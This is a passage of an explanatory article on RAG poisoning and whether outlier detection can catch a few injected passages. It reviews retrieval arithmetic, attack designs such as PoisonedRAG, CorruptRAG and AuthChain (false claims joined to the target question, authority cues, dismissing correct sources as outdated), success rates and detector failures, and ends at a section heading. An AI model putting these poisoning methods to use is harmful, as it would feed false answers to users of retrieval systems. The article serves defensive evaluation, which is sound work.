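# Can statistical outlier detection stop RAG poisoning when only a few texts are injected?

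## How retrieval works and what an outlier detector looks for

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives each question together with passages fetched from a document collection, called the corpus. The passages supply information missing from the model's training data, which ends at some date and covers specialised fields unevenly. Google's AI Overviews, the search engine Perplexity and many in-house company assistants work this way. RAG is vulnerable because anyone who can add text to the corpus can get text into the model's input.

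In RAG poisoning, an attacker picks a question (the target question) and a false answer to it (the target answer), then adds one or more poisoned passages to the corpus, hoping the system will retrieve them and change its answer. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry, part of a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also covers planted text that carries malicious instructions, but the concern here is false answers. Outlier detection, one family of defences, measures some property of each text and flags those whose value is rare among texts assumed to be clean. Whether this can work against a handful of passages depends on how retrieval ranks texts and what a detector counts as rare.

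### From question to answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early demonstration of the attack, split the process into retrieval and answer generation. Before any question arrives, an encoder, a neural network trained to give texts of similar meaning similar outputs, turns every text in the corpus into an embedding. This is a vector, a list of numbers; the BGE-large encoder produces 1,024 of them per text. When a question comes in, the same encoder or a companion trained alongside it produces an embedding for the question too. The retriever then scores each text by its similarity to the question, often with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

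cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the text's embedding. The numerator is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. Many systems rescale every embedding to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product. The system gives the model the question and the k texts with the highest scores, called the top-k, and the model uses those texts to write its answer.

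Three dimensions are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that a question about the year a bridge opened has the embedding (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A passage on the bridge's history has the embedding (2, −1, 2), also of length 3. The dot product is 4 − 1 + 4 = 7, so the cosine is 7/9, or 0.78. The same sum for four other passages gives this ranking:

| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the question | Rank |
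|---|---|---|---|
| History of the bridge | (2, −1, 2) | 0.78 | 1 |
| The river it crosses | (0, 3, 4) | 0.73 | 2 |
| Bridges of the county | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 3 |
| The town's railway | (2, −2, 1) | 0.44 | 4 |
| A bread recipe | (−2, 1, 2) | 0.11 | 5 |

With k = 3, the model reads the first three. Now an attacker adds a passage with the embedding (6, 6, 7). Its length is 11 and its dot product with the question is 32, which makes the cosine 32/33, or 0.97. The passage ranks first and pushes the county list out of the top three.

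To be retrieved, a poisoned passage only has to beat the k-th best score for the question it targets. Adding unrelated documents doesn't raise that score, so the size of a corpus offers little protection. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, measured that score at about 0.68 in a corpus of 100,000 documents with k = 10, while their attack vectors scored about 0.98.

Working systems are often more complicated. They may split documents into shorter chunks before embedding them, and a second model may rerank the retrieved passages before the language model sees any. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) treats both steps as further obstacles for the attacker, who has to write poisoned text that still works after them without knowing exactly where documents will be split.

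### Who can write to the corpus

Most of this research assumes an attacker who can only add text. In *InceptionRAG* (2026), the attacker can insert a small number of fabricated documents but cannot edit or delete existing ones. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows only one document per target question and no changes to the retriever, the model or the question. Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Zou and colleagues considered a white-box attacker, who has the retriever's parameters, and a black-box attacker, who does not. Neither can read the corpus or query the model. The white-box case is plausible because many systems use retrievers that anyone can download.

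An outsider can get text into a RAG system by planting it in a source the system ingests. Wikipedia is the standard example, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of its documents. Pathak and Sharma add crawled web pages, user uploads and customer-support tickets, which production systems take in continuously. Inside companies, *DenialRAG* (2026) points to internal wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports.

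The crawled page is the easiest of these to try. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes how the reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own little-visited website that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* describes how criminals planted fake posts, PDFs, reviews and support pages so that chatbots would give out fraudulent phone numbers. The figure of 374 affected companies comes from one security firm, Vigilance Security. Both cases are evidence that outsiders can plant text that chatbots will retrieve. We can learn little about detection from them, because these chatbots search the live web rather than a fixed corpus screened by a detector.

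Poisoning a model's training data alters the model itself. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study in which as few as 250 documents were enough to do this. RAG poisoning is a different attack that changes only the text retrieved for the model.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, if p(x) is the probability density of normal data, anomalies are the points where p(x) falls below a small threshold τ. Because p(x) is unknown for text, detectors instead use a score that should rise as a text becomes more unusual. A common score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. Other detectors use distances between embeddings, including distances that account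 for how the embeddings of clean texts are spread.

An outlier score only ranks texts, so the defender also needs a threshold for flagging them. This is usually set by scoring a sample of clean texts and taking a high percentile of their scores. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the 95th percentile, accepting that about one clean text in twenty will be flagged. The defence in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also takes its thresholds from the observed clean scores, so it need not assume that they follow a bell curve. Some defences instead use a fixed threshold chosen by hand.

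A threshold set at a percentile of a clean sample may flag a different share of new clean texts. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, re-implemented several published defences and compared the share of clean texts each was designed to flag with the share it did flag. A perplexity filter designed to flag 1% flagged 0.3%, while an embedding-based detector with the same target flagged 10.3%.

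Invented counts make the error rates concrete. Say that a detector examines 10,000 clean texts and 50 poisoned ones:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Poisoned | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean texts flagged, which in the table is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages let through, 10 out of 50, or 20%. These two rates and the threshold that produced them make up the detector's operating point. A lower threshold would catch more poisoned passages but also flag more clean texts. Even at a 1% false-positive rate, 100 of the 140 alarms are false because clean texts far outnumber poisoned passages.

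Many papers instead report a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned passage as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC involves no threshold, it can be high even when the deployed detector catches nothing. If every poisoned passage scores higher than exactly 97% of clean texts, the AUROC is 0.97, but a threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores misses them all. Kumar and Sahaym got nearly this result with their own detector. After one change to the poisoned passages, its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at the threshold it used. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false positives cut the miss rate to about 32%.

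### Unusual compared with what?

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* gives the example of a temperature below freezing, which is an anomaly in the Amazon but normal in Antarctica. Whether a retrieved passage is unusual similarly depends on which of three populations the detector compares it with.

An outlier can be a passage that is unusual compared with the rest of the corpus. A detector can check for this when a document is added, before any question has retrieved it. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) uses this approach to find "hubs", texts that appear in the results for an abnormal number of unrelated questions. With a threshold at the 99.9th percentile, it caught every hub that the researchers had planted.

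A passage can be an outlier relative to the question, in which case the detector measures how well the two fit. *BiRD* (2026) compares the ranking from the question to the passages with the reverse ranking from a passage, based on the observation that the two rankings agree unusually well when the passage is poisoned. Such a check needs the question, so it normally runs at retrieval time. Xian and colleagues avoid this restriction by assuming the defender already has a list of questions to protect and clean documents that go with them.

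An outlier can also be a passage that is unusual among those retrieved for the same question. A set-level filter compares the top-k passages with one another to find one that differs from the rest, or a group of passages that are too similar.

Whether the poisoned passage from the bridge example looks like an outlier depends on what it is compared with. It is unremarkable in the corpus, since any specialised page lies close to some question and far from most others. Its similarity to its question is extreme, at 0.97 where the best clean passage reached 0.78. It also stands out among the retrieved passages, which score 0.97, 0.78 and 0.73. If the attacker adds two more passages, with embeddings (4, 4, 7) and (7, 4, 4), both score 0.96. The top three scores become 0.97, 0.96 and 0.96, so a filter that looks for a gap in the scores finds none, though one that looks for near-copies might still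 flag the passages.

Measurements on real encoders agree with the toy example. Xian and colleagues found that under Contriever, a widely used encoder, clean passages retrieved from medical textbooks lay about 70° from their questions, a cosine of 0.34. Poisoned passages lay much closer. Under MedCPT, an encoder trained on biomedical text, the clean angles ranged from 41° to about 52°, so a defender has to learn the normal range separately for each encoder.

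Corpus-wide tests can overlook the same closeness. The check that Pathak and Sharma attacked rejects a document at ingestion if too many of several thousand reference questions would retrieve it. A vector placed exactly on the target question, the closest possible match, still passed that check for 50.6% of the 10,200 questions they tried. In those cases, too few of the reference questions would have retrieved it to trigger a rejection.

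The same detector can succeed or fail depending on the clean texts used to test it. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier to recognise coordinated batches of poison at ingestion. Its AUROC was 1.00 when the clean batches were established corpus content, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they placed the clean batches in the same thinly covered region as the attack.

Set-level comparisons can also fail, because the attacker may supply most of the set. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested a detector that uses the retrieval scores of the five fetched passages. When one passage was poisoned, the detector intercepted 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target, but it intercepted none when all five were poisoned.

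### What "suffice" means

Outlier detection is enough if, without any other defence, it keeps the attack success rate low against an adaptive attacker while keeping its false-positive rate acceptable to an operator. The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and writes the poisoned texts to evade it.

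Attack success is the right measure because the miss rate can make a detector look more effective than it is. If a detector misses 20% of poisoned passages and an attacker adds five for one question, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the misses are independent. Attack success could be lower, since a passage that gets past must still reach the top-k and change the model's answer. The test also has to use an attacker who adapts to the detector, because attackers can learn how published defences work. An attacker who took account of Kumar and Sahaym's detector got 97.7% of the poisoned documents past it.

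The false-alarm rate an operator can accept depends on the workload it creates. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* uses an alert budget of 0.1% of the corpus, and Pathak and Sharma calibrate to 1%. In the corpus of 2,681,468 texts that Zou and colleagues attacked, someone would have to review about 2,700 clean texts at 0.1% and almost 27,000 at 1%. At retrieval time, false alarms instead remove legitimate passages. If a filter wrongly drops 1% of clean passages, about 5% of questions will lose at least one, assuming five passages per question and independent errors.

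The condition that no other defence is in place means that any drop in attack success can be attributed to the detector. Checks on who wrote a document, or a model that compares several sources before it answers, can lower attack success by themselves, so a system that has them may be safe even if its detector catches very little.

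## How one to five passages can change an answer

Most research on RAG poisoning builds on PoisonedRAG, which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. Zou and colleagues injected five short passages per target question into a corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions. Later attacks come close to that rate with a single passage. How these attacks work determines how much text a detector has to find and what that text has to look like.

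### The optimisation problem and its two conditions

Call the target questions Q₁ to Q_M and their target answers R₁ to R_M. The attacker may add N passages for each question. If D is the clean corpus and Γ is the set of all the poisoned passages, the attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ) is the set of top-k passages retrieved for question Qᵢ from the corpus with the poisoned passages added, and LLM(…) is the answer the model generates from them. 1[…] equals 1 if that answer matches the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

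An attacker who can neither read the corpus nor query the model cannot compute this, so Zou and colleagues replaced the problem with two conditions for each passage. The retrieval condition is that the passage reaches the top-k for its target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when it reads only that passage. They reasoned that a passage that produces the target answer alone would probably also do so among other passages.

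The retrieval and generation conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is about as similar to it as possible, but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues handled this by building each passage from two parts. A language model wrote a false claim of about 30 words to meet the generation condition, and the rest of the passage was there to get it retrieved. In the black-box setting, the rest was just the target question. In the white-box setting, they also used the retriever's parameters to adjust the wording so that the passage's embedding was closer to the question's. Making a passage takes little effort. Writing the claim took fewer than three GPT-4 queries on average, and the white-box adjustment took about 26 seconds.

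On Natural Questions, a benchmark that pairs questions with a Wikipedia corpus, passages containing only the question text filled all of the top five places but produced the target answer for only 3% of questions. Passages containing only the false claim filled 48% of the places and produced the target answer for 69% of questions. Passages containing both filled 96% of the places and produced it for 97%.

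On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one article, the false claim alone took 99% of the retrieval places, and the attack succeeded every time. Evidently, a plain false statement about the right subject can rank high enough without any added text, which leaves a detector with less to find.

### Results by number of passages, by k and by model

The 97% figure comes from a setup that favours the attacker, who injected five passages into a system that retrieved five. Clean text hardly ever reached the model. To see what happens when it does, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five and measured the attack success rate again, including on MS-MARCO, a benchmark with a corpus of web documents:

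| Poisoned passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With one poisoned passage and four clean ones, the model gave the attacker's answer about half the time. On Natural Questions, adding a second poisoned passage raised the attack's success rate by 28 percentage points, more than the third, fourth and fifth combined.

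Retrieving more passages reduces the share that are poisoned. With k = 50, five poisoned passages make up a tenth of those retrieved, and the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for a defence that multiplies the length of every input, and the attacker can raise it again by injecting more passages.

The choice of model made little difference. Across eight models, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 88% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 97% for several others, including GPT-4. Zou and colleagues also tested Self-RAG and CRAG, two more elaborate designs that assess whether retrieved text is relevant before relying on it. The attack still succeeded 73% to 87% of the time, since a poisoned passage is relevant to its question. An agent that searched in several steps and reasoned between them resisted the attack better, with attack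 success rates of 52% to 72%.

### Why the neighbourhood matters and corpus size hardly does

Five passages in 2,681,468 are about two in a million. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a chatbot with 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, almost eight times as many, and it succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets. Success rose from 99% to 100% on the HotpotQA questions and from 91% to 94% on MS-MARCO. The corpora differ in content as well as size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the extra millions of texts gave no protection.

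As in the bridge example, a poisoned passage only has to outscore the texts closest to its question. Any evidence against it that the model reads also comes from those texts, and there is often little of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted how many of the top five passages supported the correct answer for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. For most queries, fewer than three did. So an attacker typically has to compete with only one or two correct passages, even in a corpus of millions.

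Dahal and Xiong injected one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded how much of the known supporting text remained in the top five retrieved passages. The attacker's target answer appeared in 10 of 21 cases (48%) where all the supporting text remained, 31 of 57 (54%) where some did, and 19 of 22 (86%) where none did.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the share of correct documents given to GPT-4o. The researchers chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, then edited genuine documents to give a wrong answer. The edited documents succeeded 17.9% of the time when half of the documents were correct, and 2.5% of the time when three quarters were. A plain false statement therefore rarely succeeds when most of the documents are correct and the model already knows the answer.

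The attack also has little effect on questions it doesn't target. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 untargeted questions. In the black-box setting, only 0.3% of them retrieved any poisoned passage, and none of the answers changed. An operator tracking the system's overall accuracy would see nothing wrong.

### Attacks built for a single passage

Zhang and colleagues argued that outnumbering the correct passages takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice, and limited the attacker to one passage per question. The attacker has no access to the retriever but knows the correct answer, which anyone can learn by asking the system beforehand. In their attack, CorruptRAG, the attacker uses this knowledge to write a passage that asserts the target answer and dismisses the clean passages that contradict it as out of date. In a second version, a language model rewrites the passage as coherent prose so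 that it can also influence answers to related questions.

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, targets questions that link several facts. Clean evidence for such a question is usually spread across several documents. AuthChain identifies the entities and relations in the question, then generates one passage that covers all of them and leads to the false answer. It also adds signs of authority, such as institutional backing and a recent date. In the test with 118 questions, these signs raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 2.5% to 46.1% when three quarters of the documents were correct.

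Both teams also tested a single black-box PoisonedRAG passage for comparison. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rate across the models each team used, with one poisoned passage per question and k = 5:

| Attack and study | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| CorruptRAG, both versions | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |
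| PoisonedRAG, tested in *One Shot Dominance* | 44–67% | 49–69% | 25–57% |
| AuthChain | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |

AuthChain averaged 77.8% on Natural Questions, 87.0% on HotpotQA and 81.5% on MS-MARCO. CorruptRAG's numbers are generally higher, but this evidence isn't enough to rank the two attacks because the studies used different models and only CorruptRAG builds the correct answer into its passage.

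A more persuasive passage also depends less on the other retrieved passages being weak. CorruptRAG's success rate barely changed when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages (k) from 5 to 30. They also tested a defence that gives the model additional correct knowledge. On Natural Questions, this defence reduced the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage from 69% to 14%, but it reduced the success rate of CorruptRAG's basic version only from 97% to 80%.

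AuthChain was easier to weaken. AstuteRAG, a method in which the model checks retrieved text against its own knowledge, limited its success rate to between 11% and 52%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Three rounds of related dialogue before the target question also lowered its success rate on GPT-3.5, from 74%–90% to 54%–61%. The researchers suggest that the dialogue may contain evidence for the correct answer.

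### What the extra passages add

Dahal and Xiong tested why five poisoned passages work better than one, even though one can be enough. In these removal controls, they took passages out of the model's input and generated the answer again. Their main experiments used PoisonedRAG passages, k = 5 and Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. With five passages injected per question, the target answer appeared for 92 of 100 questions on Natural Questions and 96 of 100 on HotpotQA. When they kept only one poisoned passage at a time, at least one passage reproduced the target answer by itself in 91 of the 92 Natural Questions cases and all 96 HotpotQA cases.

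The poison clearly caused most of these answers. Of the 92 on Natural Questions, 90 did not contain the target before the attack, and 87 of those 90 no longer contained it after Dahal and Xiong removed every poisoned passage.

So the passages rarely depended on one another. But these controls don't show that one passage is as effective as five. On HotpotQA, the five had filled the top five places, so when only one was left, there was no clean text alongside it. When Dahal and Xiong injected only one passage per question, and clean passages kept most of the other places, the target appeared for 60 questions on HotpotQA and 64 on Natural Questions. The extra passages probably help because each takes a place that a correct passage would have had.

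Suppose that poisoned passages fill the top five results and a filter removes four of them without fetching replacements. The model then reads only the remaining poisoned passage, and a single passage was often enough to change the answer when the model read nothing else. A filter that catches 80% of the poison may therefore barely lower the attack success rate unless it also replaces what it removes with clean text.

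Dahal and Xiong also looked for attacks that split the false claim between texts. They wrote passages meant to produce the target answer only when combined with genuine evidence already in the corpus. In 311 attempts with Llama 3 8B, the target appeared in 27 answers, and only 7 of those needed both the passage and the evidence. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, no answer needed both. The attacks that work today put the whole false claim in one passage, where a content check might find it.

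### Mentioning the target answer and endorsing it

Nearly all of these success rates depend on string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the output. An answer that mentions the false claim in order to reject it counts as well. Dahal and Xiong rescored their saved answers with a language model, GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer actually endorsed the target. The counts below are out of 100 questions:

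| Benchmark and passages injected | Target string present | Judged to endorse it | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, five | 96 | 77 | 10 |
| Natural Questions, one | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, five | 92 | 59 | 25 |

For a single passage, the endorsement rate was 35% or 42%. Counting every uncertain case as an endorsement would raise it to only 44% or 53%. String matching also found the target in 17 HotpotQA answers and 2 Natural Questions answers when the corpus contained no poison. In a blinded audit, people agreed with 64 of the judge's 69 definite verdicts on endorsement.

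Zou and colleagues had checked string matching by hand and found a much smaller gap. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, string matching counted 97% of attacks as successful and people counted 92%. For PaLM 2, people counted slightly more than string matching did. The smaller gap may be because their system asked the model for short answers, which leave little room to bring up a claim and then dispute it. Still, published rates for single-passage attacks could be well above the share of users who would be misinformed, especially where the model writes long answers. AuthChain's rates also rely on string matching.

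Even after the correction, the undefended system gives false answers to a third of the targeted questions when one short passage is injected for each, which is a serious failure.

### Limits of the laboratory evidence

Few results are available for models released in 2026, and none of the attack rates given so far were measured on one. Zou and colleagues tested PaLM 2, GPT-4 and their contemporaries. The newest model Zhang and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, and the newest in *One Shot Dominance* is a version of DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025. Even Dahal and Xiong, writing in 2026, used Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B.

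The older results are mixed on whether newer models would resist poisoning better. Model size alone made little difference. With one passage injected on HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 70B gave the target answer for 57 questions, against 60 for Llama 3 8B. But when models could already answer from training and half of the documents were correct, GPT-4o accepted plainly edited documents 17.9% of the time, against 37.6% for GPT-3.5. Current models can probably answer more of the benchmark questions from training and could resist better on those. That would help less with recent or private facts that no model has learned in training, which is where RAG is most useful.

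The attacker in these experiments also knows the target question, but its exact wording matters little. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting their passages, success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. With reworded questions, AuthChain lost at most six points on any model and benchmark, and sometimes gained a few.

An attacker may not even need to target a particular question. Indicator, a news site, describes work by Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov on deep-research agents, which search the web at length and write a report. The agents often relied on the same handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic, however the user phrased the request. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages led agents to recommend products and investments that don't exist, including a cryptocurrency.

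The main experiments are also limited to questions with one short factual answer, because those are easy to score. When people ask for advice, summaries or explanations, there may be no single target answer, and partial influence is harder to measure.

### A suspected case outside the laboratory

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of what it suspects is RAG poisoning by a Russian influence operation. The study, *GEO for Geopolitics* by Miller, Perry and Devine, examines the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. "GEO" stands for generative engine optimisation, which means making web content more likely to appear in AI answers.

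*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers tested how chatbots treated the organisation's material. They took 50 claims from ten of its articles, wrote prompts about them in English, French and German, and gave the prompts to models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The claims were extreme, for example that Ukraine was processing the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

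Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports a total of 3,000 responses. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning the user about the source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. All five models cited the organisation favourably at least once.

These percentages are not attack success rates. The researchers built the prompts around the propaganda, so 16.6% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter it. The counts also don't measure how the models would have answered if the organisation's pages had been missing from the search results, the kind of comparison Dahal and Xiong's removal controls provide. The models tested are not always the ones the public uses. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the study had used a retired model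 available only to developers, and Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished product.

The claim that someone arranged the material for AI systems to find is an inference. Miller supports it with an audit of the operation's websites, which found that 98% of pages let AI crawlers extract text without limit. The study also traced citations to 437 different links across a network of sites, which made one source look like many. The network is fair evidence of deliberate amplification. The crawler settings are weaker evidence, because many ordinary sites that want search traffic are equally open. Neither finding proves that AI models were the intended audience. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* calls the study's claims about Russian disinformation unproven.

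*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, offers a rival explanation for such citations. It examined chatbots that cited Kremlin-linked sites and found little evidence that anyone had manipulated them into doing so. The article attributes the citations to data voids, subjects on which credible sources have published little or nothing. Few reputable outlets write about an invented atrocity, so the propagandist's page may be the closest match to a question about it, whether or not anyone designed it for a chatbot. In a data void, a poisoned passage has no clean passages to compete with, and this is the condition in which a single passage did best in Dahal and Xiong's experiments.

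## The case that poisoned passages stand out in embedding space

The argument for outlier detection starts from the two conditions that Zou and colleagues derived, retrieval and generation. People don't usually write documents to meet either condition. A page about a bridge, for example, answers many questions about the bridge moderately well. The attacker's text must outrank such pages for one question while asserting something that none of them asserts. Supporters of detection expect a text written to do both to fall in a part of embedding space where clean texts are rare.

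The attacker can't easily give up either closeness to the question or a strong claim. A passage further from the question would look more ordinary but might drop out of the top-k, and one with a weaker claim might leave the answer unchanged. The defender already has the embeddings, because retrieval needs them, and checking them takes little time. When Kumar and Sahaym timed several defences on one desktop processor, a detector that used only embeddings took 0.37 milliseconds per question, while scoring the retrieved texts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took about half a second.

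### Perplexity, duplicates and vector length

The first filters that researchers tried were simpler. One relied on perplexity, which is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Garbled text scores much higher, so a filter can flag everything above a threshold. This looked promising against white-box attacks, which distort the wording of a passage to move its embedding.

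Zou and colleagues computed the perplexity of every clean text in the corpus and every poisoned passage. Any threshold that caught most of the poisoned passages also flagged a large share of the clean texts. White-box passages were only slightly easier to catch than black-box ones. They suggest the poison is hard to detect because GPT-4 wrote the false claims, so those read well, and the rest of a black-box passage is an ordinary question. The paper names cl100k_base, from OpenAI's tiktoken library, as the model used to compute perplexity, but that is a tokeniser, which only splits text into tokens, so it is unclear which language model supplied the probabilities.

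Kumar and Sahaym ran a GPT-2 perplexity filter on poisoned Natural Questions passages written by GPT-4, and it missed all of them, with an AUROC of 0.773. On medical passages that they generated themselves from the attack's template, the filter missed only 6%, with an AUROC of 0.993. The template's sentences were stilted, while GPT-4's were fluent. Perplexity filtering therefore catches stilted writing, which an attacker with a good language model has no reason to produce.

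Duplicate removal works only if the attacker repeats the same text. Zou and colleagues computed a SHA-256 hash for each text and deleted texts that shared one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. The attack success rate did not change on any of the three benchmarks, because GPT-4 had worded each false claim differently. A looser filter can look for near-copies by comparing embeddings. *CleanBase* (2026) uses the similarity between poisoned documents for the same target to detect them. Kumar and Sahaym's filter, which combined hashes with embedding similarity, missed 68% of the Natural Questions passages. It missed 99% after they deleted the target question from the start of each passage, so most of the similarity had come from the shared question.

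A third filter measures the norm (length) of the embedding vector, ‖x‖. Xian and colleagues found that it detected fewer than half of their poisoned documents with two encoders, MedCPT and SPECTER (trained on scientific papers), but over 95% with Contriever. This is probably because Contriever gives longer texts larger norms and the poisoned documents differed in length from the clean ones, so the filter was in effect measuring text length. The filter can't work in the many systems that rescale every embedding to length 1, because all the norms are then equal.

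### Poisoning medical question answering in 225 ways

A vector's norm discards its direction, which holds most of the information. Xian and colleagues make the best-developed case for using direction in a 2025 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They first attacked medical retrieval systems to learn what successful poisoned passages look like.

The experiments covered all 225 combinations of three corpora (medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and about two million PubMed abstracts), three encoders, five sets of medical questions and five kinds of planted information. The planted information included invented personal details, invented diagnoses and passages from PoisonedRAG about unrelated subjects. Each poisoned document consisted of a question followed by the planted information. An attack counted as successful if the document ranked first or second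 for its question. The rates below therefore measure only retrieval, not whether the attack changed an answer. Each cell gives the lowest and highest rate across the corpora and kinds of information.

| Question set | Average question length, in tokens | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 | 98–99% | 95–100% | 99–100% |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 71–85% | 69–95% | 80–84% |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 68–83% | 63–92% | 61–68% |
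| PubMedQA | 24 | 89–99% | 78–98% | 71–84% |
| BioASQ | 17 | 81–99% | 80–98% | 58–64% |

The document usually ranked in the top two even though the planted text had nothing to do with the question. Long questions helped, presumably because the planted text was then a small part of the document. But length can't be the full explanation. Xian and colleagues attribute the high rates on PubMedQA to its long questions, yet by their count those questions average only 24 tokens.

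The attack depended little on the exact wording of the questions. When GPT-4 rephrased them after the attack, the poisoned documents still ranked in the top two for 52% to 98% of the questions in the textbook corpus, and for about 80% or more in most combinations.

### Orthogonal augmentation

Why does adding irrelevant text to a question do so little harm to its ranking? Xian and colleagues trace this to a property of encoders that they call orthogonal augmentation. Write f(q) for the embedding of a question, f(p) for that of the added text and f(q ⊕ p) for that of the two joined together. When f(q) and f(p) are close to perpendicular, the joined text has roughly the embedding

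f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, with v · f(q) ≈ 0

The added text moves the embedding, but sideways. Taking the dot product with the question gives

f(q) · f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

so a retriever that ranks by dot product scores the poisoned document about as highly as it would score the question itself.

In the bridge example, the question's embedding is (2, 1, 2), and its dot product with itself is 9. Adding the perpendicular shift (1, 0, −1) gives (3, 1, 1), whose dot product with the question is still 9. The history page, the best clean passage, scores 7.

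Many retrievers rank by cosine similarity, which a shift perpendicular to the question's vector does lower, here from 1 to 0.90. A perpendicular shift as long as the question's vector would lower it to 0.71, an angle of 45°. A passage shifted that far would still outrank the clean passages under Contriever, which lie about 70° from their questions.

Xian and colleagues tested whether joining another text to a medical question shifts the embedding in a direction perpendicular (90°) to the question's own embedding. The angle averaged 92.5° to 99.1° for Contriever and 95.9° to 98.9° for MedCPT. Texts on the same subject can still have embeddings that are far apart. Two random batches of MedQA questions lay about 70° apart, although all the questions were biomedical. An attacker could therefore add relevant text and still benefit from this effect.

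The attack also depends on clean documents matching the question poorly. Using the textbook corpus, the researchers measured the dot product of each question with its five best clean passages as a share of the question's dot product with itself. With Contriever, that share was only 15% to 28%, depending on the question set. With MedCPT it was 45% to 69%, so an encoder trained for the field narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

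If clean passages lie almost at right angles to the question and the poisoned document lies close to it, then the poisoned document also lies almost at right angles to the clean passages. This premise is an idealisation, since the measured angles were well short of 90°, especially under MedCPT. But detection only requires the poisoned document to differ from the clean passages in a direction in which they seldom differ from each other.

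### A distance that accounts for spread

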